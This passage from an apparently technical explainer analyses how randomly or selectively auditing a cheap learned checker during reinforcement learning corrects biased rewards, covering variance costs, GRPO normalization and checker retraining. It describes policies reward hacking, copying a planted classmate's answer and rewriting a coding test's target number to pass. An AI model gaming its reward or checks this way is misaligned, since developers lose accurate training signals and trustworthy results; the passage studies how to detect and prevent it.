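Suppose p is 0.1 and the learned checker accepts a wrong answer, so g is 1 and y is 0. The answer usually earns 1, but in one case out of ten it earns 1 − 10, or −9. On average it earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9), which is 0, the correct reward. The same holds for any score:

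(1 − p) × g + p × [g + (y − g) ÷ p] = y

The corrected reward is therefore unbiased, which means that it equals the true verdict on average, whatever errors the learned checker makes. A policy can't gain on average by exploiting them. But the reward for a single answer can be far off, and Wang gives its variance around the true verdict as

(1/p − 1) × (y − g)²

If scores and verdicts are all 0 or 1, (y − g)² is 1 when the learned checker is wrong and 0 when it's right. Averaged over all answers, the added variance is (1/p − 1) times the checker's error rate. If the checker is wrong on 12% of answers, the added variance is 1.08 at p = 0.1 and 0.12 at p = 0.5. The variance of the exact verdicts is at most 0.25, so auditing one answer in ten adds more than four times as much variance as the verdicts themselves have.

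More rollouts can average out this noise, as with random checker errors, but the extra rollouts need audits too. If half of the answers are right, the total variance at p = 0.1 is 1.33, so the developer needs about 5.3 times as many rollouts to match the precision of checking every answer. Auditing one in ten of them still takes 53% as many reference checks as judging every answer in the smaller run. Even with much rarer audits, this share can't fall below 48%, the error rate divided by 0.25. If the learned checker is free, auditing at p = 0.1 is cheaper than full checking only when a reference check costs more than nine rollouts.

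If the 12% of errors were purely random, the developer would do better not to correct them. With both error rates at 12%, J is 0.76, so by the earlier rule of thumb, the developer would need only 1.7 times as many rollouts and no reference checks. The correction adds noise, but it is worthwhile when errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn to exploit.

Wang tested it in such a case, with a small language model doing arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a classmate's answer that was right only 30% of the time. Half of the cheap score came from a learned checker, and the other half was a bonus for copying the classmate. Wang tried audit rates of 5% and 20%, and the audited runs in this table used 5%.

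| Reward | Reference checks | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score alone | 0 | 31.8% | 40.6% |
| True verdict if audited, otherwise cheap score | 1,242 | 32.0% | 42.3% |
| True verdict ÷ 0.05 if audited, otherwise 0 | 1,288 | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Corrected reward | 1,263 | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| True verdict on every answer | 25,600 | 98.2% | 96.7% |

With the learned score, the policy learned to copy. Substituting true verdicts without dividing by p hardly helped, because 95% of the average reward still came from the learned score. Both rewards that divide by p prevented the copying, and including the learned score mainly made training faster. Final accuracy was surprisingly close to that of full checking, given how noisy the rewards were. The model could already solve around 80% of the problems, so full checking probably supplied far more verdicts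 than necessary. Checking only some answers may work less well on harder tasks.

### When GRPO undoes the correction

GRPO complicates this correction because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are wrong but accepted, the other four are rejected, and an audit catches one of the accepted answers. The rewards are −9, three 1s and four 0s. After the division, the caught answer's advantage is −2.6, and the three uncaught wrong answers each get +0.6. Replacing the −9 with −900 would give almost the same advantages. The division therefore removes most of the large penalty meant to make up for the missed audits, and the correction becomes biased.

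Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found this effect in a coding task where a policy could pass the test by rewriting the number it was supposed to reach. With 28% of accepted answers audited, 19% of rollouts late in training still cheated when GRPO divided by the standard deviation, compared with under 1% when it didn't. A correction that keeps the division also stopped nearly all the cheating. It audits whole groups at random, calculates the advantages with and without the true verdicts, and divides the difference by p.

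However, policies trained with this random-audit correction were 8 to 11.5 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with a targeted method at the same audit rate. Checking every accepted answer gave about the same accuracy as the targeted method. Since random audits and the full check produce the same update on average, the lower accuracy must come from the randomness of the audits. In a second coding environment, the two audit methods led to about the same accuracy, but accuracy there barely changed even when cheating was widespread.

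The targeted method audits whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest answers passed. If k of K answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of √((K − k) ÷ k). In a group of eight, that is 2.6 if only one answer passes but 0.4 if seven do, so catching a wrong answer that passed alone prevents a much larger wrong update. A passing answer that the audit finds wrong gets a reward of −1 instead of 0. If all the passing answers in a group are wrong, correcting their rewards to 0 would make every reward equal, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A reward of −1 pushes the policy away from the trick.

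In the second environment, this method nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order with the same penalty left cheating in 36% to 52% of rollouts. But the method isn't guaranteed to be right on average, and it doesn't look for correct answers that the cheap check rejects. It also failed when the budget fell to 10% of accepted answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reference check in both environments was cheap enough to run on everything.

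Random audits are much better at measuring error rates than at correcting individual rewards. If 500 random audits find 12% errors, the true rate is probably within three percentage points of that, however many answers went unaudited. With an audit probability of p = 0.1, ten training steps of 512 rollouts provide about 500 audits. The developer of a learned proof checker could therefore have noticed its rising error rate during training without running Lean on every proof. The audits must be random to be representative. In the hybrid Lean scheme, Lean gave verdicts only on the proofs it finished quickly, so those verdicts are weak evidence about errors on slow proofs.

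### Retraining on fresh verdicts

Each audit also produces a new labelled answer from the current policy that the developer can use to retrain the learned checker. In Wang's experiment, another version of the corrected reward used earlier audits to adjust the checker's score. In this version, answers were audited more often where the score had been less reliable, and each correction was divided by that answer's probability of being audited.

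The checker must train only on earlier batches. If it trains on an audited answer before scoring it, its score may simply reproduce the verdict, so y − g shrinks towards zero and the audit corrects nothing, even though similar errors remain on unaudited answers. Wang's main training method avoids this by recording the scores for each batch before updating the model that produced them.

Published schedules for updating the checker range from never to after every batch. The EPFL team kept its Lean checkers fixed. DeepSeekMath-V2 retrained its verifier in rounds, partly on automatic labels. Wang's main method updates its scoring model in every training iteration.

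Most of the cost comes from the verdicts. Wang's adjusted version used 1,288 audits during training, plus 4,096 labelled answers to build the original checker. If each verdict took an hour on a GPU at the invented rental price, the audits would cost about $4,600 and the initial labels $14,700. Checking all 25,600 answers would cost $92,000. Updating a small classifier adds little to this, but updating a large checker can add a lot. Retraining the EPFL checkers from scratch for each run would take more GPU time than the hybrid scheme saves. Continuing from the existing checker with a few thousand new verdicts should take much less.

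The measured benefit of adjusting the score is small so far. At an audit rate of 5%, average accuracy during training was 94.9% with the adjustment and 94.2% without it, with audits chosen the same way in both versions. Each version was run only three times, so chance could explain the difference. Final accuracy was about 98% in both. A stronger test would need a longer run in which the policy keeps finding new tricks.

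Retraining the checker also lags behind the policy. If a new trick appears in 1% of answers and the developer audits 10% of the 512 rollouts in each step, an audit catches the trick about once every two steps. The checker may need dozens of examples to learn to detect it, and meanwhile training makes the trick more common. A checker trained only on recent verdicts may stop detecting older tricks, so the developer should keep some old examples in its training data.

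### What each method protects against

| Use of the expensive checks | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only answers that pass a cheap check | Wrong answers that fool the cheap check | Right answers that it rejects |
| Check selected steps | Work wasted after a bad decision | Bad steps that look good to the small model |
| Audit at random | Hidden errors, and average rewards that favour exploitation | Noisy individual rewards |
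| Retrain on fresh verdicts | A checker that falls behind the policy | New tricks until enough audits have caught them |

Screening is the best choice when right answers are rare and the quick check seldom rejects them. Of the four methods, only random audits can reveal an unsuspected blind spot, and they can address the main weakness of screening with little extra work. In the earlier example, the quick check rejects 73% of programs, and about one in 70 of those rejected is good. Sending a random 5% of the rejected programs to the full evaluation raises the average from 28 hours per program to 32. With 512 programs per step, these audits would find about 26 wrongly rejected programs in 100 steps. That is too few to recover most of the good programs lost, but enough to estimate how many are lost and to show which kinds the quick check wrongly rejects.
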